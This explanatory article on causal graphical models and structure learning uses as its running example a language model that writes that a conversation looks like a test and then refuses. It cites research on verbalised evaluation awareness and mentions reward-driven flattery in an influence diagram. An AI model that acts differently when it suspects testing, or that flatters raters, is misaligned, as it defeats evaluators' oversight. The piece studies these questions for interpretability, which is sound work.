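# Probabilistic graphical models for understanding and controlling AI systems: what structure learning can and cannot reveal

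## What is a probabilistic graphical model, and what parts of an AI system can it describe?

A probabilistic graphical model describes how uncertain quantities depend on one another. It consists of a graph, whose nodes are the quantities and whose links represent direct dependence, and numbers that specify the strength of each dependence. Much of the model's information is in the missing links, each of which represents an independence. Engineers use these models in medical diagnosis, speech recognition and the decoding of noisy signals, and biologists use them to map which genes regulate which. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) traces the modelling of causes with mathematical diagrams to the statistics of the 1920s, especially the work of the American biologist Sewall Wright.

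A large language model computes an enormous number of values for every word it produces. A person could read and check a graph with a few dozen well-chosen nodes, if someone could find the right one. Structure learning is the attempt to learn such a graph from data instead of drawing it by hand. What it can reveal depends first on what the graph's arrows mean.

### Why a graph saves numbers

The joint distribution of n yes-or-no variables assigns a probability to every combination of their values. There are 2ⁿ combinations, and their probabilities must add up to one, so specifying the distribution takes 2ⁿ − 1 numbers. That is 7 numbers for three variables and 1,073,741,823 for thirty, which is too many to estimate from ordinary data or to learn anything from by reading.

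The rules of probability allow one to write any joint distribution as a product, one variable at a time:

P(x₁, …, xₙ) = P(x₁) · P(x₂ | x₁) · P(x₃ | x₁, x₂) · … · P(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)

This saves nothing by itself. The last factor alone needs 2ⁿ⁻¹ numbers, and the total comes to 2ⁿ − 1 again. The saving comes when a variable depends directly on only a few of those before it. One draws an arrow from each of these few, its parents, and drops the rest from the formula:

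P(x₁, …, xₙ) = ∏ P(xᵢ | parents of xᵢ)

The result is a directed acyclic graph (DAG), a set of nodes joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting node. Describing a yes-or-no variable with k yes-or-no parents takes 2ᵏ numbers, so if none of the thirty variables has more than three parents, 240 numbers are enough. A DAG together with the probability of each variable given its parents is a Bayesian network.

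A small example will serve for most of what follows. Suppose an investigator records three facts about each of many conversations with a language model:

- T: the model writes, somewhere in its reasoning, that the conversation looks like a test.
- C: the model is in a cautious state, which the investigator reads from its activations (the numbers that the parts of a neural network compute for a given input).
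- R: the model refuses the request.

The full table for T, C and R needs 7 numbers. The graph T ← C → R needs only 5 (one for C, two for T and two for R) because it has no arrow between T and R. The missing arrow means that T and R are conditionally independent given C: once the investigator knows C, learning T reveals nothing more about R.

Suppose the model is cautious in 20 percent of conversations. When it is cautious, it voices a suspicion that it is being tested (T) half the time and refuses (R) 80 percent of requests. When it is not cautious, it voices the suspicion 5 percent of the time and refuses 10 percent of requests. Overall, it then refuses 24 percent of requests, but it refuses 60 percent of those where it voiced a suspicion and 18 percent of the others. T and R therefore look strongly connected when considered on their own. Among the cautious conversations they are not connected,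 because the model refuses 80 percent of requests whether or not it voiced a suspicion.

### Reading independences off the graph

One can find the independences that a DAG implies from the paths between variables, without using any numbers. A path is any route along the links, whichever way the arrows point. Three arrangements of arrows matter.

In a chain, T → C → R, the written suspicion causes caution, which causes refusal. This is possible in a language model because the text it has already written is part of the input for what it writes next. In a fork, T ← C → R, caution causes both the written suspicion and the refusal. The chain and the fork produce the same pattern in the data, where T and R are dependent but become independent once we hold C fixed.

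A collider behaves in the opposite way. It is a node into which two arrows on a path point, as R is in T → R ← C. Suppose T and C are independent, each occurs in a fifth of conversations, and the model refuses exactly when at least one of them is present. Over all conversations, knowing T does not help predict C, but among refusals it does. If a refused conversation contains no remark about a test, the model must have been cautious. If it does contain one, the probability of caution is 20 percent, the same as in all conversations. Conditioning on the collider has made its two causes dependent. An auditor who saves only refused conversations does this unintentionally, and may report a negative relation between suspicion and caution that does not exist across all conversations.

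The general rule is d-separation. A set of variables Z blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in Z, or a collider that is not in Z and has no descendants in Z. If Z blocks every path between X and Y, it d-separates them, and X and Y are independent given Z. The condition on descendants covers cases such as a log that automatically flags most refusals, because selecting on the flag has the same kind of effect as selecting on the refusal.

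*d-Separation* (Geiger, Verma and Pearl, 2013, dating from 1989) shows that every independence this rule finds holds in every distribution that factorises along the graph. No rule that uses only the graph could find more, because any independence that d-separation misses fails in at least one such distribution. Given two sets of variables, the paper's algorithm finds every variable that the first set separates from the second. It runs in time proportional to the number of arrows, so it works on large graphs. A particular distribution may still contain extra independences by coincidence, which is a serious problem when inferring the graph from data.

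Undirected graphical models, or Markov random fields, have links without arrows. Two variables are independent given any set of nodes that cuts every path between them. These models suit mutual dependence, such as that between neighbouring pixels, but they cannot express the independence pattern of a collider.

### Arrows that mean causes

The arrows in a Bayesian network show one way to factor a joint distribution, and there are usually several. The definition so far doesn't require an arrow to run from cause to effect.

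Davis (2023), in *Bayesian Networks Aren't Necessarily Causal*, shows this with a fictional record of four variables over 140,000 days: rain, whether a sprinkler was on, whether the pavement was wet, and whether it was slippery. A textbook procedure for building a network from such a record takes the variables in some order and gives each one, as its parents, the smallest set of earlier variables that makes it independent of the other earlier ones. With the order rain, sprinkler, wet, slippery, the procedure gives the expected graph, in which rain and the sprinkler make the pavement wet and the wetness makes it slippery. With the order wet, sprinkler, slippery, rain, it draws arrows from the wet pavement to the sprinkler and to rain, and from the sprinkler to rain.

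The second network correctly reproduces all sixteen rows of the table, and both networks give a 25 percent probability of rain. Their predictions differ only when someone intervenes. If a person keeps the pavement dry with a tarpaulin, the sensible network still gives a 25 percent chance of rain, while the absurd one, with its arrows taken as causes, gives about 3 percent.

Readers of the post disagreed about how much this proves. One pointed out that the sensible network needs 8 numbers and the absurd one 9, so simplicity favours the right answer even without an experiment. Another relabelled the same table, with camping in place of wet and tiredness in place of rain, so that the 9-number network became the natural causal story. They disagreed about whether an exact independence in the data (here, between rain and sprinkler) could be an accident. If it could not, the extra arrow in the absurd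 network is enough to rule it out. Other networks can't be distinguished this way. The chain T → C → R and the fork T ← C → R have the same number of arrows, need five numbers each and fit exactly the same tables. They belong to one Markov equivalence class, the set of all DAGs that imply the same conditional independences.

A causal graph is a DAG whose arrows mean direct causation. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (Schölkopf and von Kügelgen, 2022) defines X as having an effect on Y if setting X to different values can give different distributions of Y. Setting a variable from outside is called an intervention and is written do(X = x). An intervention overrides whatever normally determines X, so we delete the arrows into X from the graph and the factor for X from the product formula, and leave the other factors unchanged.

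The same recorded data lead to different predictions under the chain and the fork when an investigator controls whether the remark about a test appears. If the investigator makes it appear in every conversation, refusals rise to 60 percent under the chain. Under the fork, they stay at 24 percent, because the remark has no effect on caution and the model is still cautious in 20 percent of conversations. If the investigator deletes the remark everywhere, refusals fall to 18 percent under the chain and stay at 24 percent under the fork.

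Merely seeing the remark is different from inserting it, because a remark that arose in the normal way is evidence about its causes. In the fork, seeing T raises the probability of caution from 20 to 71 percent, while inserting T leaves it at 20. The correct calculation therefore averages over caution as it occurs in all conversations:

P(r | do(t)) = Σ P(r | t, c) · P(c), summed over the values of c

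Pearl (2018), in *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, uses this same formula to show how a causal assumption lets us predict the effect of an action from passively collected data. The formula is valid if C is the only common cause of T and R, even if T also affects R directly. Pearl also warns that a graph with every possible arrow implies no independence, so no data could contradict it and the answer depends entirely on the assumptions. If C were not recorded, it would be an unmeasured confounder, a common cause that the formula could not correct for.

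The same question arises with real models. Evaluators have observed that reasoning models refuse more often when their written reasoning mentions being tested. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) reports an intervention inside one such model, QwQ-32B, that made both the mentions and the refusals rarer. The loss of the written mentions explained only 4 to 10 percent of the fall in refusals, and the uncertainty around those figures includes zero. For that model, on the 440 questions of one benchmark, the fork is closer to the truth than the chain, with most of the connection running through internal causes that the mention and the refusal share.

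### Equations, and three levels of question

A causal graph with probability tables is enough for predicting what interventions do on average. Questions about a single case need more. A structural causal model supplies it by giving each variable an equation,

Xᵢ := fᵢ(parents of Xᵢ, Uᵢ)

where Uᵢ is noise, meaning everything outside the model that also affects Xᵢ. The sign := marks an assignment with a direction, and one cannot turn the equation round as one could in algebra. An intervention replaces the equation for the variable with a constant.

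Schölkopf and von Kügelgen give an example in which X is pure noise and Y := 3X + U, where U has mean 0 and variance 1. If we observe X = 2 and Y = 6.5, we can calculate what Y would have been had X been 1. The observation implies that U = 6.5 − 3 · 2 = 0.5. Keeping this value of U and setting X to 1 gives Y = 3 · 1 + 0.5 = 3.5. Without the observation, the intervention do(X = 1) would give only a distribution of Y with mean 3.

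Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels according to what it takes to answer them. For the refusal example they look like this:

| Level | Question | What can answer it |
|---|---|---|
| Association | Do conversations with a remark about a test end in refusal more often? | Logs of conversations |
| Intervention | Would deleting the remark change how often the model refuses? | An experiment, or logs together with a sufficient causal graph |
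| Counterfactual | This conversation contained the remark and ended in refusal. Would it have done so without the remark? | In general, a structural causal model |

Under the fork, the answer to the counterfactual question is certainly yes, because the remark does not cause refusal. Under the chain, the tables are not enough to answer it. They show that the model is cautious in 71 percent of conversations with the remark and 12 percent of those without, but not whether it would have been cautious in this particular conversation without the remark. Determining that requires the equations and the noise.

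An answer at a higher level also yields answers at lower levels, but not the reverse. Pearl argues that no amount of passive data is enough by itself to determine the effect of an intervention, and no controlled experiment shows how the patients who took a drug would have fared without it. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) cites a 2022 theorem by Bareinboim and colleagues showing that for almost all structural causal models, observational data do not determine the answers to interventional or counterfactual questions. Answering them requires an experiment or an added assumption.

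*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) applies the three levels to research on refusal. If a classifier can predict refusal from a layer's activations, that is association. It shows that the information is present in that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal, since an earlier layer might drive both the activations and the refusal. If changing the activations changes the refusal rate, that is an effect of intervention under the test conditions, and it may not carry over to new kinds of prompt. Joshi and colleagues find that researchers often describe evidence from one level in the language of a higher one.

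### Three graphs one can draw for an AI system

The nodes of a graph can represent parts of an AI system, things in the world, or the system together with the people around it. The evidence for the arrows differs in each case.

**The internal components** of a model form a graph that engineers know, because they wrote it. In the notation of Joshi and colleagues, the activations at layer l are a fixed function of those at layer l − 1, a⁽ˡ⁾ = f⁽ˡ⁾(a⁽ˡ⁻¹⁾), starting from the input and ending at the output. These equations are already a structural causal model. It is unusually convenient to study because a researcher can run the same prompt again with one activation changed, which a doctor cannot do with a patient. Activation patching does this with a value taken from another prompt. But the known graph has far too many nodes, and a person can interpret few of them. A graph over T, C and R is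 a coarse summary of it, and nobody knows in advance which summary is correct, or whether "caution" is a single variable. The arrows in the summary therefore have to be assumed or learned, even though the underlying computation is fully known.

**The world the system has learned about.** The nodes are things like diseases and symptoms, or prices and sales, and the arrows are the causal relations that the system's answers reflect. Researchers have to infer this graph from answers to questions or from activations, because nobody wrote it into the system. It may differ from the causal graph of the world, which is often unknown too. In Davis's pavement example, two systems could predict every row of the record equally well, while one of them would wrongly predict that covering the pavement with a tarpaulin prevents rain. Accurate prediction on familiar data therefore does not reveal which causal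 graph a system uses, if it uses one.

To describe **the system together with its users and its training signal**, analysts use an influence diagram, which is a causal graph with added nodes for an agent's decisions and for what it is trained or built to maximise. A simple diagram for a chatbot might have arrows from the user's question to the answer, from the answer to the user's rating, and from the rating to the reward used in training. An analyst can then ask which of these variables the system would gain by influencing. The arrow from rating to reward is known, because engineers wrote the code for it, but the arrows that pass through users are assumptions about people. Analysts need data, preferably from an experiment, to find out whether ratings respond to accuracy, to flattery or to both.

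## Which causal graphs can independence data tell apart?

An investigator cannot distinguish the chain T → C → R from the fork T ← C → R using conversation logs, however long the logs are. Many other causal graphs also fall into groups whose members are indistinguishable in this way. *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models* (Verma and Pearl, 1990) gives a simple test for whether two graphs belong to the same group. The test also shows which features of a causal graph an investigator can hope to learn from independences.

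### The equivalence theorem

Two DAGs over the same variables imply the same conditional independences exactly when they share two features:

- the same adjacencies, meaning that arrows join the same pairs of variables, whichever way they point;
- the same colliders whose parents are not adjacent.

Researchers call a collider with non-adjacent parents a v-structure, or an immorality, since no link "marries" its parents.

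The theorem holds because both features can be read off the independences. The first is adjacency: two variables are adjacent exactly when no set of other variables separates them. If they are adjacent, nothing blocks the direct link. If A and B are not adjacent, at least one is not a descendant of the other, say B is not a descendant of A. Then the parents of A separate them. If a path leaves A through a parent, that parent blocks it, because the parent is in the set and is not a collider on the path. If a path leaves A through a child, it starts out along the arrows and must reach a collider, because B is not a descendant of A. The first collider it reaches is a descendant of A, so neither that collider nor any of its descendants can be a parent of A without creating a cycle. The collider therefore blocks the path.

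Suppose C is adjacent to both A and B, which are not adjacent to each other. If C is not a collider between them, the path through C stays open unless we condition on C, so every separating set contains C. If C is a collider, conditioning on it opens the path, so no separating set contains C. We can therefore tell whether C is a collider by finding just one separating set and checking whether C is in it.

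Graphs with the same independences must therefore share both features. For the converse, Verma and Pearl use induction to show that when two graphs share both features, every open path in one has a matching open path in the other. A single arrow shows why the remaining directions are free. As Jahn, Eberhardt and Schulman (2025) recall in *Lower Bounds on the Size of Markov Equivalence Classes*, one can reverse an arrow A → B without changing any independence exactly when A and B have the same parents apart from A itself. If Z stands for those shared parents, then

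P(a | z) · P(b | a, z) = P(b | z) · P(a | b, z)

because both sides equal P(a, b | z). Reversing the arrow changes how one writes the distribution and leaves the distribution alone.

Verma and Pearl summarise each Markov equivalence class by a pattern, a graph that keeps the arrows on which all members agree and shows the other links as plain lines. Some arrows outside the v-structures also have a fixed direction. For example, we can add a log entry F, which flags refusals, to the earlier collider T → R ← C. Both arrows into R are fixed, because T and C are not adjacent. The link between R and F must then point to F. If it pointed to R, then R would be a collider between T and F, and T and F would be independent, but in the data T predicts F. If nothing relevant is missing from the record, passive data are enough here to establish that refusals cause flags.

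Inferring a class of graphs from data also requires assuming faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data comes from the graph, not from coincidence or determinism. Verma and Pearl note that one can always contrive probabilities that produce extra independences. They accept the assumption because such cases have measure zero among all the probabilities a graph allows, though this is less reassuring in practice than it sounds.

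### Three graphs that fit one table

The following numbers are invented. T, C and R stand for the remark, the caution and the refusal, as before.

- P(T=1) = 0.5
- P(C=1 | T=1) = 0.9 and P(C=1 | T=0) = 0.1
- P(R=1 | C=1) = 0.8 and P(R=1 | C=0) = 0.2

Multiplying the probabilities along the chain T → C → R gives the joint distribution. For example, the top left entry is 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.36.

| T | C | R = 1 | R = 0 |
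|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.36 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.36 |

The fork T ← C → R fits this table with P(C=1) = 0.5, P(T=1 | C=1) = 0.45/0.5 = 0.9, P(T=1 | C=0) = 0.05/0.5 = 0.1, and the same refusal rates given C as before. The top left entry is again 0.5 · 0.9 · 0.8 = 0.36. The reversed chain T ← C ← R fits with P(R=1) = 0.5, P(C=1 | R=1) = 0.8, P(C=1 | R=0) = 0.2, and the fork's probabilities for T given C, which make the same entry 0.5 · 0.8 · 0.9 = 0.36. The other seven entries also match for both graphs. Even with a perfect record of infinitely many conversations, an investigator would have no evidence for one of these graphs over the others.

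Suppose the developers train the model never to voice suspicion, and the training changes nothing else. This is the intervention do(T=0). Under the chain, the model is then cautious in 10 percent of conversations, and its refusal rate falls from 0.50 to 0.1 · 0.8 + 0.9 · 0.2 = 0.26. Under the other two graphs, the remark has no effects, so the refusal rate stays at 0.50. The last column of the next table gives the result of suppressing the cautious state instead.

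| Graph | Refusals before | After do(T=0) | After do(C=0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → C → R | 0.50 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| T ← C → R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| T ← C ← R | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

If the refusals protect users, the developers would want to know before training whether it will remove nearly half of them, but they cannot tell from their logs. Other knowledge might help. For example, if the model always refuses at the end of its answer, after any remark about a test, they can rule out the reversed chain, because an effect cannot come before its cause. The chain and the fork would both still be possible.

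The collider T → C ← R has the same adjacencies as these three graphs, but its v-structure at C implies instead that T and R are independent. If they were, half of the conversations that contain a remark would also contain a refusal. The table gives P(R=1 | T=1) = (0.36 + 0.01)/0.5 = 0.74. With enough conversations to show that the gap between 0.74 and 0.50 is not due to chance, the investigator can rule out the collider without an experiment.

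Only the faithfulness assumption rules out a graph with all three links, which could also reproduce the table if the extra arrow between T and R had zero strength.

### How many graphs share a class

The 25 DAGs on three variables fall into 11 classes. The graph with no arrows is a class by itself. The six graphs with one arrow form three classes of two. The twelve graphs with two arrows form six classes, two for each choice of middle node. One of the two contains only the collider, and the other contains the remaining three graphs, like the class above. The six graphs with three arrows imply no independences and form a single class.

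In *Enumerating Markov Equivalence Classes of Acyclic Digraph Models*, Gillispie and Perlman (2013) used a computer to sort every DAG with up to ten nodes by equivalence class. The ten-node case took about 2,250 hours of processor time on a minicomputer from the mid-1990s.

| Nodes | DAGs | Classes | Classes per DAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 0.667 |
| 3 | 25 | 11 | 0.440 |
| 4 | 543 | 185 | 0.341 |
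| 5 | 29,281 | 8,782 | 0.300 |
| 10 | about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁸ | 0.268 |

The ratio soon levels off, and Gillispie and Perlman estimated that it approaches 0.267. Schmid and Sly (2022), in *On the number and size of Markov equivalence classes of random directed acyclic graphs*, proved that it approaches a positive constant. They quote a slightly lower estimate, about 1 in 3.94, or 0.254. The exact counts fit 0.267 better, because by ten nodes each added node lowers the ratio only a tiny amount, and that amount roughly halves each time.

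So the average class has fewer than four members. About 27 percent of the ten-node classes have only one member, so independences determine the direction of every arrow in those graphs. But these classes contain only about 7 percent of the ten-node graphs. At the other extreme, the graphs on n nodes with every possible link form a single class of n! members, or 3,628,800 for ten nodes.

These averages give equal weight to every DAG, and most DAGs are dense. Jahn and colleagues studied sparse ones, which people usually hope to find because they can read them. If the average number of links per node stays fixed as the graph grows, the expected size of the class grows almost exponentially with the number of nodes. They prove this by looking for nodes whose only parent has no parents. Reversing the arrow between such a node and its parent gives another DAG in the same class. If k of these pairs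 share no nodes, their arrows can be reversed independently, so the class has at least 2ᵏ members, which for twenty pairs is over a million.

The result is asymptotic and does not give class sizes for graphs of a few dozen nodes. The size of a class can also overstate how much remains undetermined. The million graphs in the example have the same adjacencies and differ only in twenty binary choices about edge direction.

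### When some causes are unmeasured

So far we have assumed that the investigator recorded every common cause of the variables in the graph. Without that assumption, more graphs fit. Here T ↔ C means that the remark and the caution share an unmeasured common cause, such as an odd tone in the request. The graph T ↔ C → R implies the same independence as the chain, and it still does if we add T → C.

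In this last graph, the refusal rate after do(T=0) no longer has to be 0.26 or 0.50. The intervention changes nothing in the half of conversations that had no remark anyway, and the cautious ones among these make up 0.05 of all conversations. For the other half, we can't tell from the records how often the model would have been cautious without the remark. It could be anywhere from never to always, so the probability of caution after the intervention could be anywhere from 0.05 to 0.55, and the probability of refusal anywhere from 0.23 to 0.53. Suppressing the remark might even raise refusals slightly.

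Unmeasured causes can hide whether an arrow exists. Jahn and colleagues give a three-node example, relabelled here as the chain T → C → R with an unmeasured common cause of C and R. T and R are dependent through the chain if one ignores C, and they remain dependent if one conditions on C, because C is a collider on the path T → C ↔ R. An additional arrow T → R would create no new dependence, so no independence test could detect it. If a graph with hidden causes is drawn uniformly at random, the expected size of its equivalence class is at least 2 raised to a multiple of n². Feedback loops add another ambiguity, because any graph with a cycle of three or more nodes has an equivalent graph in which that cycle runs the other way.

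Verma and Pearl had already shown that two measured variables remain inseparable in the presence of hidden ones exactly when the full graph contains an inducing path between them. This is a path on which every measured node between the two ends is a collider and every collider is an ancestor of one of the ends. The path T → C ↔ R qualifies because C is a collider on it and also causes R.

A maximal ancestral graph uses this idea to describe the measured variables without drawing the hidden ones. It links every pair that no set of measured variables can separate, so all equivalent graphs of this type have the same links. A partial ancestral graph then summarises the whole equivalence class by the marks at the ends of its links. If the investigator did not select the records in a way that depends on the variables, the marks have these meanings:

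- An arrowhead at B on a link with A means that B does not cause A.
- A tail at A means that A causes B, directly or through other variables.
- A small circle means that members of the class disagree about that end.

For the refusal table, the partial ancestral graph is T ∘–∘ C ∘–∘ R, with every end open. But since T and R have no link, any effect of the remark on refusal must pass through caution.

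A fourth variable can narrow the possible graphs further. Let S record whether the operator instructs the model to be strict. Suppose S and T are independent, each is dependent on C, and both become independent of R once C is known. C must be a collider between S and T, because they are independent without conditioning on it. Conditioning on C separates T from R, so C is not a collider between those two. Since the link between T and C has an arrowhead at C, the link between C and R must have a tail there. The result is T ∘→ C ←∘ S and C → R.

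The investigator has now learned from passive data that caution causes refusal. The data also rule out a hidden common cause of caution and refusal, because it would have kept the remark and refusal dependent given caution. The recorded refusal rate at each value of caution is therefore the rate that would result from setting caution to that value. The fork is also ruled out, since caution does not cause the remark. It is still unknown whether the remark causes caution or only shares a hidden cause with it.

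An arrow in an ancestral graph can result from an inducing path even when there is no direct effect. Jahn and colleagues also show that a single ancestral graph can represent an enormous number of different graphs with hidden causes.

### The causal hierarchy theorem

Even the full joint distribution, which contains more information than its independences, is generally not enough to answer every causal question. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2020) prove this in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* with the causal hierarchy theorem, which the previous section cited. Pearl's three levels are association, intervention and counterfactual. For a given structural causal model, one level collapses into a lower one if every other model that matches it at the lower level also matches it at the higher. The theorem states that the models for which any such collapse occurs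 have measure zero, so a model picked at random from a smooth distribution over all models would have zero probability of collapse.

They illustrate the gap with an imaginary drug. A quarter of patients have a natural resistance to a disease. Almost all of these patients, and nobody else, have high blood pressure, and doctors mostly give the drug to people with high blood pressure. In the records, 74 percent of treated patients survive, compared with only 32 percent of untreated ones. The treated patients do well because most of them were already resistant. But the drug harms patients without resistance. If everyone took it, 25 percent of patients would survive, compared with 40 percent if nobody did.

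The theorem still allows causal conclusions from passive data when someone supplies the causal graph. Suppose we know that, in this example, blood pressure influences the doctors' decision and nothing else links that decision to resistance. We can then use the adjustment formula from the previous section to average survival over blood pressure as it occurs in the whole population, and the same records give the correct figures of 25 and 40 percent. Bareinboim and colleagues cover such inferences in the second half of their chapter, using a set of rules called the do-calculus. With a partial graph and passive data, only some interventional questions can be answered.

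*A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (Ibeling and Icard, 2021) proves a topological version of the theorem. Collapse is rare in this sense too, and no statistical test could verify that it has occurred. Any assumption strong enough to answer counterfactual questions in general from experimental data is therefore statistically unverifiable, even when the order of the variables in time is known.

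Experiments can miss a causal effect. Suppose X and a hidden variable U are independent fair coin flips, and Y is 1 when they match and 0 otherwise. Setting X to either value leaves Y with a 50 percent chance of being 1, so every experiment on X suggests that it has no effect on Y. Yet in every case, flipping X would have flipped Y. A second model, in which Y is a separate fair coin flip, gives the same observational and experimental results.

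Language models are a limited exception. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) shows that all three levels coincide for a language model as long as one conditions only on the root variable, the one with no causes inside the causal model. Observing the root gives the same probabilities as setting it, because nothing in the graph causes it. In the worked example, T is the root of the chain, and P(R=1 | T=0) is 0.26, the same as after do(T=0). But using this rule requires already knowing which variable is the root, and in the fork the root is C.

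### Is ordinary probability enough?

Beyond his point about passive data, Pearl holds that statistics needs extra notation, such as the do-operator, even to express interventional questions. Mlodozeniec, Krueger and Turner (2025), in *Position*, argue that ordinary probability is sufficient. They propose writing down one joint distribution over every situation of interest, including the one where somebody intervenes, and then conditioning on the data as usual.

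They illustrate it with aspirin. People with worse headaches take more aspirin, and worse headaches last longer. In survey data, a higher dose can therefore go with a longer headache even if aspirin works. To find the effect of assigning a dose, Mlodozeniec and colleagues introduce a second copy of the three variables (severity, dose and duration) for a world in which someone assigns the dose. They then connect the two worlds by three assumptions:

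- Severity has the same distribution in both worlds.
- Duration depends on severity and dose in the same way in both worlds.
- In the second world, the dose is a fixed number that does not depend on severity.

These assumptions and the survey data determine the expected duration in the second world. If aspirin is effective, this expected duration falls as the dose rises. The calculation uses only the rules of probability, without the do-operator.

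The causal content is in the three assumptions, because neither the survey nor the rules of probability imply that a conditional distribution from one world also holds in another. In the refusal example, a second world could be one in which the model never voices suspicion. One analyst assumes that the rate of caution given the remark and the rate of refusal given caution both hold there, and calculates a refusal rate of 0.26. Another assumes that the overall rate of caution holds there, and calculates 0.50. Although neither analyst drew an arrow, the first has assumed the chain and the second has assumed the fork.

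Both models assign the same probability to any set of logs, so Bayesian updating on the logs cannot change the odds between them. Someone who initially gives each model a probability of one half will predict a refusal rate of 0.38 after the training, and will still predict 0.38 after reading a billion logged conversations.

Mlodozeniec and colleagues accept that such assumptions are necessary but warn that it is easy to choose the wrong ones. If the survey had also measured a substance in the body through which aspirin acts, giving that substance the same distribution in both worlds would remove most of the drug's effect from the calculation. The second analyst makes this mistake if the chain is the true graph. An overlooked common cause, such as a fever that affects both the choice of dose and the course of the headache, would also make the answer wrong.

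They think the dispute with Pearl is mostly about words. Pearl calls something "statistical" if it can be defined from the distribution of the observed variables, and in that sense his claim is correct. Many statisticians use the word more broadly and routinely model situations that differ from the one that produced their data. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, start from the point both sides accept, that causal inference needs assumptions beyond those of a purely associational analysis. The hierarchy theorem is consistent with this too, because a joint distribution over two worlds contains more information than the observed data could supply.

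The two-world approach is useful in practice because it combines experimental and passive data naturally and requires the analyst to state what carries over between the worlds. For counterfactuals, it also leaves open which sources of randomness the two worlds share. In the aspirin example, noise that reflects a patient's constitution should be the same in both worlds, but there is little reason to expect this of noise that reflects variation between tablets.

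For the plan to train away remarks about tests, the approach turns the choice between arrows into two questions about training. Would a model that no longer voices suspicion still be cautious as often, and would it still refuse 80 percent of requests when cautious? Training changes the network's weights, which affect caution and refusal as well as the remarks, so the developers would need evidence from the retrained model to assume that either rate stays the same.

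## How do algorithms learn a graph from data?

An algorithm that uses only independences can at best return the Markov equivalence class of the true graph. Checking every graph is impractical, since ten variables already allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ DAGs. Some algorithms delete links by testing independences, and others search for a graph with a high score. A third group adds assumptions about the equations or the noise, which can make it possible to identify a single graph within a class.

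### Deleting links one test at a time

The PC algorithm takes its name from Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, two of its inventors. Khamseh, in *Methods for Causal Inference*, runs it on a graph in which A and B both cause C, and C causes D:

A → C ← B, C → D

Suppose the investigator has recorded all four variables and has enough data for every independence test to give the right answer. The algorithm then runs as follows.

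1. Link every pair. This gives six links: A–B, A–C, A–D, B–C, B–D and C–D.
2. Test each pair without conditioning on anything. A and B are independent, because C is a collider on the only path between them. Delete A–B. The other five pairs are dependent.
3. Test the remaining pairs given one other variable. A and D are independent given C, and so are B and D. Delete A–D and B–D, and note that C separated both pairs.
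4. Test the remaining pairs given two other variables. No set separates A from C, B from C or C from D, so these three links stay.
5. Look for colliders. A and B both have links to C but not to each other, and they were independent without conditioning on C. C must therefore be a collider between them, which gives A → C ← B.
6. Direct the last link. If it ran D → C, then C would be a collider between A and D, and conditioning on C could not have separated them. The link must be C → D.

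PC recovers the whole graph here because the equivalence class has only one member. The collider fixes two arrows, and the third must point from C to D because reversing it would create a new collider. If the investigator had not recorded B, the other three variables would form the chain A → C → D, and PC would return the links without directions.

With n variables, each pair has 2ⁿ⁻² possible conditioning sets, which is about 280 trillion for fifty variables. PC avoids most of these tests by conditioning only on current neighbours of one of the two variables. This is enough because two variables that are not adjacent in the true graph are independent given the parents of one of them. If the tests are correct, PC never deletes the link between a variable and its parent, so those parents are always among the neighbours. *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models* (Glymour,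 Zhang and Spirtes, 2019) reports that PC can handle at least tens of thousands of variables when the graph is sparse and the independence tests are fast.

The guarantee assumes faithfulness, no hidden confounders and, in effect, unlimited data. *Causal discovery methods in psychological research* warns that with real data, one wrong test can affect the entire graph. A variant called PC-stable finishes all tests with conditioning sets of a given size before deleting any links, so the result depends less on the order of the variables.

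Glymour and colleagues describe a case in which researchers later tested the PC algorithm's output with experiments. The researchers wanted to find genes that influence when the plant *Arabidopsis thaliana* flowers, and had data on the activity of 21,326 genes in only 47 samples. They ran PC on 100 random halves of the data. For each gene, they estimated the effect on flowering time under every DAG in the resulting class and kept the smallest estimate, so they never had to choose between equivalent graphs. Of the 25 highest-ranked genes, 5 were already known to affect flowering time. The researchers could test 9 of the others in mutant plants, and 4 of those affected flowering time. The ranking was a useful guide to which experiments to run, even though 47 samples are too few to learn a trustworthy graph of all 21,326 genes.

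Fast Causal Inference (FCI) allows for hidden confounders. It also deletes links by testing independences, but it returns a partial ancestral graph. Every link starts with a circle at both ends, and FCI replaces a circle with an arrowhead or a tail only when the independences determine which is correct. For Khamseh's graph, it returns A ∘→ C ←∘ B and C → D, the same pattern as in the earlier example with the operator's instruction.

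FCI can sometimes show that a hidden cause exists. Suppose X affects Y, W affects Z, and an unrecorded variable affects both Y and Z. X and Z are independent, so Y is a collider between them. Y and W are also independent, so Z is a collider between Y and W. The link between Y and Z therefore has an arrowhead at each end, which means Y and Z must share an unmeasured cause.

### Searching for the graph with the best score

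Score-based methods give each graph a number that rewards fit and penalises complexity. A common choice is the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). For a graph that needs k numbers and a dataset of m records, one version is

BIC = log L − (k/2) · log m

where L is the highest probability that the graph can give to the data, and higher scores are better.

Suppose an investigator has 1,000 conversations that follow the previous section's table of remarks, caution and refusals. Adding an arrow T → R to the chain T → C → R raises k from 5 to 7, which increases the penalty by log 1000, or about 6.9. T and R are independent given C, so the two extra numbers can fit only noise. They raise log L by about 1 on average, and by more than 6.9 in only about one in a thousand datasets. Deleting the link between T and C reduces the penalty by about 3.5 but lowers log L by about 368. The score therefore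 favors keeping the link between T and C and leaving out T → R.

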